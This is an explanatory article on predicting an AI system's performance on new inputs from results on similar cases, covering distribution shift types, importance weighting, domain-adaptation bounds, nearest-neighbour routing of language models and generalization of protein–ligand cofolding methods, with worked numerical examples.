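# Predicting how an AI system will behave on new inputs from how it behaved on similar ones

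## What does it mean to estimate behaviour from similar cases?

People test an AI system on some inputs and then use it on others. A hospital buys a diagnostic model that a different hospital evaluated, or a company releases a language model to users who will ask things no tester thought of. Running the system on the new inputs and checking its answers would show how it behaves on them, but checking requires right answers, which often come late or not at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who learns only months after granting a loan whether the borrower has defaulted. Until then the lender has to estimate, naturally by starting from results on similar cases and correcting them for known differences.

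Suppose a system finds the payment date in documents. In testing, it is right on 90% of short documents and 60% of long ones. Short documents make up 80% of the test set, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. A new office wants to use the system, but only 30% of the office's documents are short. If the system is as accurate on each length there as it was in testing, its overall accuracy will be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

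The new office is the target case: the new input, task or setting for which somebody wants an estimate. The test is the comparable, an observed case similar enough to the target case to start from. The 15 points between 84% and 69% are an adjustment, an explicit correction of the comparable's result for a stated difference. (The share of short documents fell by 50 points, the system is 30 points better on short documents than on long ones, and half of 30 is 15.) Property valuers work the same way when they start from the price of a similar house nearby and take something off for the missing garage. The general form is

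estimate for the target case = observed result on the comparable + sum of the adjustments.

Economists use a calculation related to this sum, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973. It splits a gap between two groups into a part due to their different make-up and a part due to different outcomes for similar people. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a version for AI models. Its example is a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

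Write e(A, B) for the model's error rate when the mix of people is that of A and the link between a person's characteristics and having a job is that of B. Let W be West Virginia, M Maryland, and S a mix of the kinds of people common in both. The nine-point rise in error is then

e(M, M) − e(W, W) = [e(S, W) − e(W, W)] + [e(S, M) − e(S, W)] + [e(M, M) − e(S, M)].

The first bracket is large if the model already made many errors in West Virginia on the kinds of people found in both states. The second holds the people fixed and changes the state, so it picks up people whose records look alike but who differ in their chances of having a job. The third covers people who are common in Maryland and rare or absent in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues work backwards from a drop they have already measured, but a forecaster has to estimate the brackets beforehand, and only the first can be estimated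 from old answers and new inputs alone. The other two contain error rates that nobody can know without right answers from Maryland, so the forecaster must assume something about them. In the document example, the assumption was that short and long documents would be as easy in the new office as in the test.

The calculation can go wrong in three ways. One is that the past cases may be too different from the new ones. The 60% for long documents might come from ten-page contracts, while the new office's long documents are two-hundred-page scanned bundles. Adjusting for the mix of documents will not fix this, because the 60% was measured on a different kind of document.

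Another mistake is to adjust wrongly for a real difference because its effect has been misjudged. This is easy to do, because the size of a difference is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that methods for detecting changes in data do not adequately measure how those changes affect performance. Many changes have no effect on a given model's performance and some improve it, according to *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022). Leest and colleagues planted faults in twelve weeks of past data from a music service and followed a model that predicts which subscribers will fail to renew. In week six, a failed lookup of user profiles affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how payment methods were coded mattered more.

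The remaining risk is that the new cases differ from the earlier ones in a way nobody listed. In week eight of the same run, the model's performance fell sharply and the estimate missed it. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish. *Why did the Model Fail?* notes that the cause can be something the model never receives as input, so listing more of its inputs may not help here.

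### Kinds of difference

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which people tested a system and the data it now receives, which are then called out-of-distribution. If X is an input and Y is its right answer, or label, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives two ways to factor the probability of a pair: P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y). The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

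Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the right answer for a given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Another example is an office that starts receiving more long documents.

Under label shift, the frequency of each right answer, P(Y), changes, but the inputs with a given answer look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the example of a clinic that sees fewer infected patients because prevention has reduced infections, but whose infected patients have the same symptoms as before.

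Under concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes. Two people of the same age and schooling, one in each state, may have different chances of being employed. This difference is the middle bracket of the Maryland sum.

The system's accuracy on new inputs can depend on whether the change is covariate shift or label shift. Suppose a cruder system calls every short document an invoice and every long one a contract. Of 100 test documents, 72 are short invoices, 8 short contracts, 8 long invoices and 12 long contracts, so it scores 84%. Another office then sends a pile that is half short and half long. Under covariate shift, 90% of short documents are still invoices and 60% of long ones are still contracts, so the system will be right 75% of the time. Under label shift, the share of each type that is short stays the same, at 90% of invoices and 40% of contracts. For half of a pile of 100 to be short,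 it must then contain 20 invoices and 80 contracts. The system gets 18 of those invoices and 48 of those contracts right, which is 66%.

Somebody who sees only the lengths of the new documents cannot tell which figure to believe. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the general point that the same labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs are compatible with one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so a method that gets one right will get the other wrong. Concept shift is worse, because even detecting it requires labels from the new setting, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains. Most work assumes covariate shift or label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of these assumptions to their intuitive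 appeal and ease of computation, and reports the criticism that neither is enough on its own for common tasks. Reweighting past results, as in the step from 84% to 69%, gives a reliable estimate only if the assumption about the type of shift is correct.

The support of the observed data is the range of inputs it covers. If the test contained no Portuguese documents, a Portuguese document lies outside the support and has no similar case to estimate from, so predicting the system's behaviour on it requires some other kind of argument.

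A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the observed data but not in the new data. The training pictures in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, are mostly of blond women and black-haired men. According to *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), ordinary models trained on these pictures to recognise blond hair tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A good score on pictures like the training ones is therefore a poor guide to how a model will classify blond men, even though the task is the same.

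Confidence of that sort isn't calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the system is right. A calibrated system is right on 80% of the documents to which it gives an 80% chance of being right. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If a system is right on 84% of the test documents, giving every document a probability of 84% is calibrated on that test but doesn't show which documents to check.

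### Four things to predict

That last case shows the difference between predicting success on a single input and predicting average accuracy on a data set. A person can know the average and still be unable to tell which inputs the system will fail on. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two driving systems in *PredictaBoard*. The first always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the second is better on average but fails at random. They argue that the first is safer despite its lower average, because a driver can take over at dusk. Conversely, someone who can predict results on single inputs well can work out the average only if they also know which inputs will arrive.

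A third target is the ranking of several models. If every candidate loses 15 points in the new office, the old scores are wrong but the ranking still holds. The ranking can change if some models lose more than others. Suppose a rival to the document system is right on 80% of short documents and 75% of long ones. It scores 79% in the test, below the document system's 84%, but 76.5% in the new office, where the document system scores 69%. Such reversals are common enough that *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) questions the unstated assumption behind most benchmarks that a model which leads on one task will lead on a related one. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a study by Piérard and colleagues which found that ranking computer vision methods on new domains is far from solved.

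A score can track accuracy closely and still rank models backwards. Yu and colleagues tested methods that score each model without using any labels from the new data. On a set of paintings, a straight line through one method's scores accounted for 88% of the variation in the models' accuracy, but the line sloped downwards. The rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, was −0.91, so anybody who chose the highest-scoring model would have got one of the least accurate. On a set of photographs, the line accounted for 91% of the variation, but the rank correlation was only 0.475 because a few very weak models produced most of the apparent fit.

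The fourth target is the frequency of a rare behaviour, and average accuracy is nearly useless for it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use answer billions a day. If a model gives out dangerous instructions once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will show no such case 99 times out of 100. At a billion queries a day, the model will give them out about 10,000 times daily. This can happen without any distribution shift, when the queries in use are of exactly the same kind as those in the test.

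### The baseline to beat

Adjusting takes effort and adds assumptions, so any method should have to show that it is more accurate than the unadjusted figure from the similar case. In the document example, the unadjusted estimate is 84% and the adjusted one is 69%. If the new office's true figure is 69%, adjusting removes 15 points of error. If its long documents happen to be easy and the true figure is 80%, the adjusted estimate is off by 11 points and the unadjusted one by 4.

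The unadjusted estimate depends on what is being predicted. For a ranking, it is the old ranking, and for a rare behaviour, it is the rate seen in testing, which is often zero. When there are several comparable cases, it can be their plain average, which *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) uses as a baseline for language models on a new task. For single inputs, it is the system's average accuracy, so every input gets the same estimate. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a scale on which that constant estimate scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. They built 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor, a second model that learns to predict whether the first will succeed on a given input. Even on questions from the same benchmark as the assessors' training data, most pairs scored close to 0, some of them below it, and the best reached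 about 0.15. These results show that the baseline is hard to beat, although the language models are not recent, the most accurate being a version of GPT-4o.

The clearest demonstration for average performance comes from the music service, where Leest and colleagues changed the data in known ways and then estimated the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model finds more of the subscribers who leave and raises fewer false alarms. They compared estimates made with no correction to estimates made with two standard ones. One correction is meant for cases where the users have changed, and the other for cases where the users are the same but their records have become inaccurate. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1.

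| What changed | No correction | Correction for changed users | Correction for faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed lookup set activity to zero in half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each correction does better than the baseline when its assumption holds and worse when it doesn't, in one case by a factor of more than three. Recorded activity falls in both single scenarios. But after the failed lookup, many users with zero recorded activity are still listening, so treating them like past users who really had stopped gives the wrong answer.

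Leest and colleagues propose a combined correction that handles both sources of change, provided someone has identified the faults in the records. It had the lowest error in most, but not all, of their comparisons across several data sets and measures. On a set of loans with some fields missing, it cut the error in estimated accuracy from 6.7 points to 1.5. For F1 on the same loans, its error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for leaving the old score unchanged.

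## How is similarity measured, and does it track success?

In the document example, length alone determined which past cases resembled a new one. Most inputs have no single feature like this, so finding similar past cases for a new question, photograph or molecule means computing how close it is to thousands of them. The estimate will be good only if the system does about equally well on cases that are close together on the chosen measure.

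### Four measures

Many methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from an input. Inputs with related content tend to get similar lists. The distance between two inputs is found by subtracting one list from the other number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The past inputs closest to the new one are used as comparables. But an embedding can preserve a text's topic and lose what makes it hard. "What is 12 times 13?" may be very close to "What is 48,127 times 90,356?", although a system that gets the first right can easily get the second wrong.

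A short distance to one past case also gives no idea how many others lie nearby. For that, one can estimate the density of the observed data around the new point. A simple method puts a small bell-shaped bump on each of the n past cases and averages the heights of the bumps at the new point x:

density at x = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)],

where K gives the height of a bump at a given distance from its centre. A value near zero suggests that x lies at the edge of the support or outside it. The answer depends on the width of the bumps, since narrow ones make every new point look isolated and wide ones hide real gaps. With hundreds of numbers per input, a reliable estimate also takes far more data than most people have. And density takes no account of difficulty. If the test contained thousands of blurred scans and the system misread them all, the density around the next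 blurred scan will be high.

To compare two whole data sets, one can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. One labels every old input 0 and every new input 1, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and counts its errors on the rest. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the sets. This method requires no right answers for the new inputs, but the classifier can use any difference between the sets, including one that doesn't affect the task. If the new office prints its logo on every page, the classifier can separate the two piles perfectly, even though the logo has no effect on finding the payment date. The measure also cannot rise once the separation is perfect, so if all the old documents had one page, it gives the same value for new documents of ten pages and of two hundred.

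Optimal-transport distance does keep rising. It treats the old data as heaps of earth and finds the cheapest way to shovel them into the shape of the new data:

distance = the smallest possible total of (share moved from old case i to new case j) × (distance from i to j).

The test had 80% short documents and the new office has 30%, so half of the earth must move from short to long. If short and long documents are one unit apart, the earth mover's distance is 0.5. Now suppose the office's long documents are huge bundles, five units from the short documents and four from the old long ones. Half of the earth moves five units and the 20% that was already long moves four, so the distance is 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. But someone has to choose how far apart the document types are, and those distances may not match the effect on accuracy. If they come from an embedding, the result will also miss any differences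 that the embedding doesn't capture.

In these basic forms, all four measures use inputs only, so none of them can detect concept shift.

### What a distance can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a system can do on new data, given how far the new inputs are from the old. The theorem covers systems that choose between two answers. In their vocabulary the old data are the source and the new data the target, and

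target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the system's error rate on the old data. The divergence d measures how much the old and new inputs differ, using a family of possible models. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old-data and new-data error rates that any single model in the family achieves.

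The proof compares the system with the best joint model, h*. If the system is wrong on a new input, either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, so the target error is at most h*'s error on the new data plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the old data. On the old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error plus h*'s error on the old data. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the old and new data.

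The terms of the bound can be worked out for the crude document system, which calls every short document an invoice and every long one a contract. Its source error is 16%. Two rules that look only at length can disagree on the long documents, on the short ones, on all or on none. Long documents make up 20% of the test and 70% of the new office's pile, so the rate at which two such rules disagree can differ by at most 50 points between the piles, and this is ½d. If documents of each length are invoices as often as before, the system's error in the new office is 31%. No other rule in the family has a lower combined error on the two piles, so λ is 16% + 31% = 47%. The bound is therefore 16% + 50% + 47% = 113%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

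Suppose instead that every short document in the new office is an invoice and every long one a contract. The system then makes no errors there, λ falls to 16% and the bound falls to 82%. The new documents have the same lengths in both cases, so unlabelled documents alone cannot determine λ, however many there are. Computing λ requires h*'s error on the new data, which can't be measured without correct labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from the source.

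They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, where the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They left out λ, reasoning that one good classifier for all products probably exists because words of praise are much the same for books and for kitchenware. The full bound also includes an allowance for estimating d from a finite sample. With 1,600 words and word pairs as features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, this allowance is about 9 by their formula, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

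The distance was still useful for ranking products. It was measured by how accurately a linear classifier could tell clothing reviews from reviews of other products. Classifiers trained to recognise favourable reviews made more errors on clothing when they had learned from more distant products. A forecaster could therefore have used the distance to choose which product's results to start from, but could not have turned it into an error rate. The estimate of d can also be too small, because the classifier may miss a difference between old and new inputs, and the guarantee requires a value that is certainly not too small.

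### Averaging over the nearest past questions

Nearest-neighbour prediction gives an estimate without a guarantee. It finds the k past questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's and averages the model's results on them. If k is 5 and the model answered four of the five correctly, the estimate is 80%. A small k makes the estimate noisy, but increasing k brings in questions that are less similar to the new one.

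Most of the evidence on how well this works for language models comes from routing. A router is a program that chooses which of several language models answers each question, to get good answers without always paying for the most expensive one. A nearest-neighbour router averages each model's score and cost over the k past questions closest to the new one, then picks the model with the best combination. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared this method with routers that learn a formula from the same past results. The scores below measure answer quality across the whole range of budgets, out of 100. The second column averages over ten collections of text questions and models. The third gives the points each router lost in a separate experiment, when it chose models for a data set other than the one it had learned from.

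| Router | Average score | Loss on a different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.35 | |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 49.23 | 3.13 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 52.68 | 2.63 |
| Linear regression | 53.14 | 3.33 |
| Small neural network | 51.71 | 4.22 |
| Graph neural network, k = 100 | 51.82 | 3.82 |
| Attention network, k = 100 | 50.18 | 4.52 |
| Perfect choice | 64.91 | |

With k set to 100, nearest neighbours beat the graph and attention networks, which took about 13 times as long to run, but it did not beat linear regression, another simple method. Its score fell the least on unfamiliar data, where it scored about the same as linear regression (73.91 against 73.70).

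Li explains the result by locality, the idea that models which do well on one question tend to do well on questions close to it. To check this, Li compared the candidate models' scores on pairs of questions. The scores agreed less as the distance between the questions' embeddings grew, with a correlation of −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on a set of school mathematics problems. Li grouped the pairs by distance, which averages out much of the scatter, so the relation may be much weaker for any single pair.

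Nearest neighbours may do well simply because a router can score highly by learning which models are strong overall, which almost any set of past questions will reveal. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *The Routing Plateau*, which tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Nearest neighbours was again among the leaders, with an average accuracy of 76.95% against 77.01% for the best method. But even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a correct model whenever the pool contains one.

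Most of that gap comes from questions that only a few models can answer. Lu and colleagues called a question hard if at most three of the nine models on a benchmark got it right. Hard questions made up 14% of the benchmark and accounted for about 65% of the gap. Nearest neighbours picked a correct model for 34% of the hard questions, while picking a model at random would succeed at most a third of the time. The three routers whose choices they charted, including nearest neighbours, favoured the models with the best overall records, although correct answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the models.

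Some of the oracle's advantage could be luck, since one of nine models may hit on the right answer by chance. Lu and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers per model and counted a model as correct only if most of them were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. They also raised the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000 and used a larger embedding network, which they retrained for the task. With these changes, eight learned routers gained 1.24 points on average but remained 13 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours, with the same extra data and larger network but no retraining, matched their average. Results on similar questions are therefore a fair guide to which model is stronger overall, but they don't reliably show which one will get an unusual question right.

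### Protein structures: success falls with similarity

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein's pocket. Cofolding methods predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that tests whether these methods work on complexes unlike those in their training data. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four methods compared: AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

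A prediction counts as a success if the ligand's atoms lie within 2 ångströms of their true positions (by a kind of average; an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and a score for the distances between ligand and protein exceeds 0.8. The similarity between a test system and a training system is the share of the protein pocket that the two systems have in common, multiplied by their ligands' overlap in the pocket, in volume and in the placement of chemical features. If the systems share 90% of the pocket and the ligands overlap by half, the similarity is 45 out of 100. Each test system gets the value for its closest training system.

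All four methods succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes the decline in the main chart as almost linear and says that success below a similarity of 80 is noticeably lower than the 80–90% that most cofolding studies report. The decline is steadiest for ligands with few close relatives in the training data. For ligands with fewer than 100, Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* puts the success rate in the least similar group at about 20%. That group is small, with 76 systems below a similarity of 20 in the listing in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, compared with 477 at 80 or more. With 76 systems, a rate of 20% is uncertain by about nine points either way.

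To test whether the unfamiliar systems are simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a physics-based program that starts from the true shape of the protein and only has to place the ligand. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the physics of the unfamiliar systems is no more difficult. The cofolding methods also still did worse on unfamiliar systems when only one system was kept from each group of near-duplicates. On the most familiar systems, a very crude method came close to AlphaFold3 by taking the closest training system and putting the new ligand where the old one had been. This is nearest-neighbour prediction with k = 1, and its success there suggests that the cofolding methods do something similar.

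Similarity did not predict every kind of quality. Among successful predictions, 67% had physically possible geometry at similarities up to 50, compared with 72% at higher similarities, a difference within the margin of error.

More training data has so far helped mainly by making more cases familiar. Boltz-2, a later model, trained on more than 25,000 additional structures. This moved many test systems into the higher similarity groups, but Boltz-2 did not do discernibly better than Boltz-1 on those that remained unfamiliar. Walters reports in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that two newer models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, also do poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

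The relation is of limited use for forecasting because the similarity measure requires the ligand's true position, which nobody knows before the experiment. To estimate success in advance, a chemist has only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, which are cruder guides. A common rule treats a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found many proteins that count as new under this rule but have the same fold, pocket and way of binding as one in the training data.

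Similarity measures that chemists can compute in advance may be unrelated to success. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested cofolding on 489 unpublished ligand structures for a single coronavirus protein. AlphaFold3 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms. Its error did not correlate meaningfully with a ligand's chemical similarity to its nearest relative in the training data, and it placed some very unusual ligands within 1 ångström.

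This doesn't necessarily contradict Runs N' Poses. All 489 ligands bind in the same pocket, and public databases already held up to 326 ligands for that protein when the systems' training data ended. Because the pocket was always familiar, only half of the Runs N' Poses measure could vary much. AlphaFold3 mostly failed when the protein took an unusual shape, predicting 4 of 19 cases in which the backbone twists and none of 20 in which a loop swings open.

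A close match in the training data doesn't guarantee success either. Walters describes a study by Nittinger and colleagues of 16 proteins, each with a main pocket and a second pocket elsewhere. Structures of ligands in both pockets had been public since before 2021 and were probably in the training data. When Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, it placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but put most of the others more than 10 ångströms away. The likely reason is that the databases hold many more main-pocket structures for these proteins, so these slightly different cases outweighed the nearly identical one.

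### Tests that are less new than they look

Developers often call a test out-of-distribution because of how they made it, for example by holding back everything after a certain date, but the held-back data can still resemble the training data. In the protein work, all the ligands in Runs N' Poses became public after the training data ended, yet 75% have a similarity above 50 to something in the training data. The figure is 87% for PoseBusters, an older benchmark that many developers use. Škrinjar and colleagues think this explains why cofolding methods usually score highly on PoseBusters.

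Holding out a whole category can be just as misleading. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined models that predict properties of materials, such as their energy. Each test set consisted of every material that contained a certain element, contained any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain type of crystal structure. These materials were removed from the training data. Although the category was then new to the model, many of the test materials lay inside the range that the remaining training data covered.

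If every chlorine compound is removed from the training data, the data still contain compounds of fluorine and bromine, which sit above and below chlorine in the periodic table and behave in much the same way. A model can do well on chlorine by interpolating between them. Removing the whole column is a stricter test because it also removes these close relatives. Someone who reads only that a model did well on elements absent from its training data could easily trust it on a material with no close relatives in that data, even though the chlorine result is not comparable to that case.

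## When does reweighting past results give the right answer?

If the old data contain the same kinds of input as the new data but in different proportions, the usual correction is importance weighting. It keeps every past result, but counts it more heavily if inputs of that kind have become more common and less heavily if they have become rarer. Let p(x) be the frequency of an input x in the old data, q(x) its frequency in the new data, and r(x) the share of such inputs that the system gets right. The system's accuracy on the new data is then

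sum over x of q(x) × r(x) = sum over x of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × r(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives the right-hand side, an average over the old data with each result weighted by q(x)/p(x). This weight, called the density ratio, is the input's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. The calculation is valid only if r(x) is the same in the old and new data, which covariate shift guarantees, and p(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in the new data.

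Suppose the test in the document example covered 100 documents, 80 short and 20 long. In the new office, 30% of documents are short and 70% are long, so each short document in the test gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each long one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The system was right on 72 short documents, which now count as 27, and on 12 long ones, which count as 42. The weights of all 100 documents add up to 100, so the estimate is (27 + 42)/100 = 69%, as before.

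The reweighted figure is less certain than the original one, because most of it comes from 20 documents. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²) = 10,000 / 256.25, or about 39. The estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 39 documents drawn in the new office. Its standard error is nearly 8 points, compared with under 4 for the original 84%. If the test had included only two long documents, the effective sample size would be about 4, and the estimate would be too noisy to be of much use even if the assumption were correct.

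When inputs are too complicated to count frequencies directly, a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones can supply the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an input probability π of being new, the density ratio is π/(1 − π). Of 100 old and 100 new documents, 80 + 30 = 110 are short, and 30 of those are new. So π is 30/110 for a short document, and the ratio is again 30/80 = 0.375.

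The estimate depends on which features the classifier uses. If it can use the logo on the new office's pages, every old document gets a weight of zero and there is no estimate. Leaving out the logo solves this, but leaving out a feature that does affect accuracy, such as scan quality, breaks the assumption that r(x) has stayed the same.

### When the right answers change in frequency

Label shift needs a different calculation, because the right answers can't be counted in unlabelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates how often each right answer occurs from the system's own predictions. It gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the model flags about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the patients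 must have changed, but the true rate of pneumonia may not be 5%.

Under label shift, patients with pneumonia look the same in January as they did in August, so the model flags the same share of them. The same holds for patients without it. If y is the right answer and ŷ the system's prediction, the share of new inputs that receive prediction i is

q(ŷ = i) = sum over j of p(ŷ = i | y = j) × q(y = j).

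We get the left-hand side by counting predictions on the new data. The terms p(ŷ = i | y = j) come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the system gave each prediction for each right answer in the old data. Only the new frequencies q(y = j) are unknown, and there are as many equations as unknowns.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients had pneumonia in August, and that the model flagged 6 of them and 4 of the other 9,990. It therefore flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the rest. In January it flags 500 of 10,000. If N of them have pneumonia, then

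0.6 × N + 0.0004 × (10,000 − N) = 500,

which gives N ≈ 827. The true rate is about 8.3%, well above the 5% that the model flags. The model has missed about 331 patients and wrongly flagged 4, so its accuracy has fallen from 99.9% to 96.7%, and nobody has had to diagnose a single January patient to find this out.

Besides label shift itself, the method requires every answer in the new data to occur in the old data, and the confusion matrix to be invertible. With two classes, this means that the system must flag them at different rates. It can otherwise be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated. But solving for N involves dividing by the difference between the two rates, so a small difference magnifies any error in them. The general error bound of Lipton and colleagues has the same feature. With n old labelled cases, m new unlabelled ones and k classes, the squared error in the estimated ratios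 of new to old frequencies is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × [(‖w‖² × log n)/n + (k × log m)/m].

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true ratios, and σ approaches zero when the system can hardly tell some of the classes apart.

This bound allows a large error in the pneumonia example, because the disease has become 83 times as common. The detection rate of 60% comes from only ten patients and has a standard error of about 15 points. The estimate of January cases would be about 660 if the rate were 75%, and about 1,100 if it were 45%. One of the later methods, called MLLS, estimates the ratios directly, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes it as performing well in practice. Recent variants first calibrate the system on the old data.

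Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between the two corrections. Lipton and colleagues cite work by Schölkopf and others that links covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects. Pneumonia causes coughing, so a cough is a stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic. Someone who reweights by how many patients cough, assuming that a cough indicates pneumonia as often as it did before the epidemic, will underestimate the number of cases.

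Occasionally the data rule out label shift. The crude document system calls every short document an invoice, so it labels 90% of invoices and 40% of contracts as invoices. If it labels 95% of a large new pile as invoices, no mix of the old kinds of invoice and contract can explain the result, because the equation would put the share of invoices at 110%. However, a share between 0% and 100% doesn't confirm label shift.

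### Two worlds with the same data

Even a cleverer method would need such an assumption, because the same past data can be followed by different outcomes. Suppose a lender's model predicts that everyone with a steady wage from the local factory will repay, and 95% of past borrowers with that wage did. One hundred people now apply with the same wages and the same records. If the factory stays open, 95 of them repay, but if it closes next spring, only 60 do.

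On the day of the forecast, the lender's files on past borrowers, repayments and new applications are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these files must give the same estimate in both. The model's true accuracy is 95% in one world and 60% in the other, so the estimate is wrong by at least 17.5 points in one of them. Collecting more applications would not help, because these would also be the same in both worlds. Importance weighting gives every past borrower a weight of 1 and estimates 95%, with no loss of effective sample size, so the calculation gives no sign that the estimate could be wrong.

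Lipton and colleagues make the general point that the task is impossible without assumptions about how inputs and answers change together. The two worlds differ in only one term of the bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. That term is λ, the lowest combined error of any single rule on the old and new data, and it equals 5% + 5% = 10% if the factory stays open and 5% + 40% = 45% if it closes. Garg and colleagues apply the argument to accuracy estimates in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), and the earlier pile of half short and half long documents is an example of it.

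An assumption can be well founded. For example, the lender may have read in the newspaper that the factory is safe. But no analysis of the loan files could have provided that support.

### How often does the relation itself change?

The factory closure is a concept shift, and reweighting old results cannot repair one. To find out how common such shifts are, researchers take cases where they do have the new labels and split the fall in accuracy into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the changed relation. The method of Cai and colleagues, which appeared earlier with the West Virginia and Maryland data, makes the comparison on a shared mix of inputs S. The frequency of an input x in S is proportional to

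p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is zero for any input that occurs in only one of the two data sets, because there would be nothing to compare it with. A classifier that tells old inputs from new ones gives the weights that turn either data set into S.

Suppose the new office later checks its documents and finds that the system is right on 85% of short ones and 50% of long ones, instead of 90% and 60%. Its overall accuracy there is 60.5%, 23.5 points below its 84% on the test. The shared mix is about 58% short and 42% long. On that mix, the system would score 77.5% at the old accuracies and 70.4% at the new ones. Concept shift accounts for that 7.1-point difference. The drops from 84% to 77.5% and from 70.4% to 60.5% are due to the change in the mix of short and long documents.

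The split is partly a matter of convention, because the changed accuracies would lower overall accuracy by 6 points on the test's mix of documents and by 8.5 on the new office's mix. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can also be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating those terms as similar in practice.

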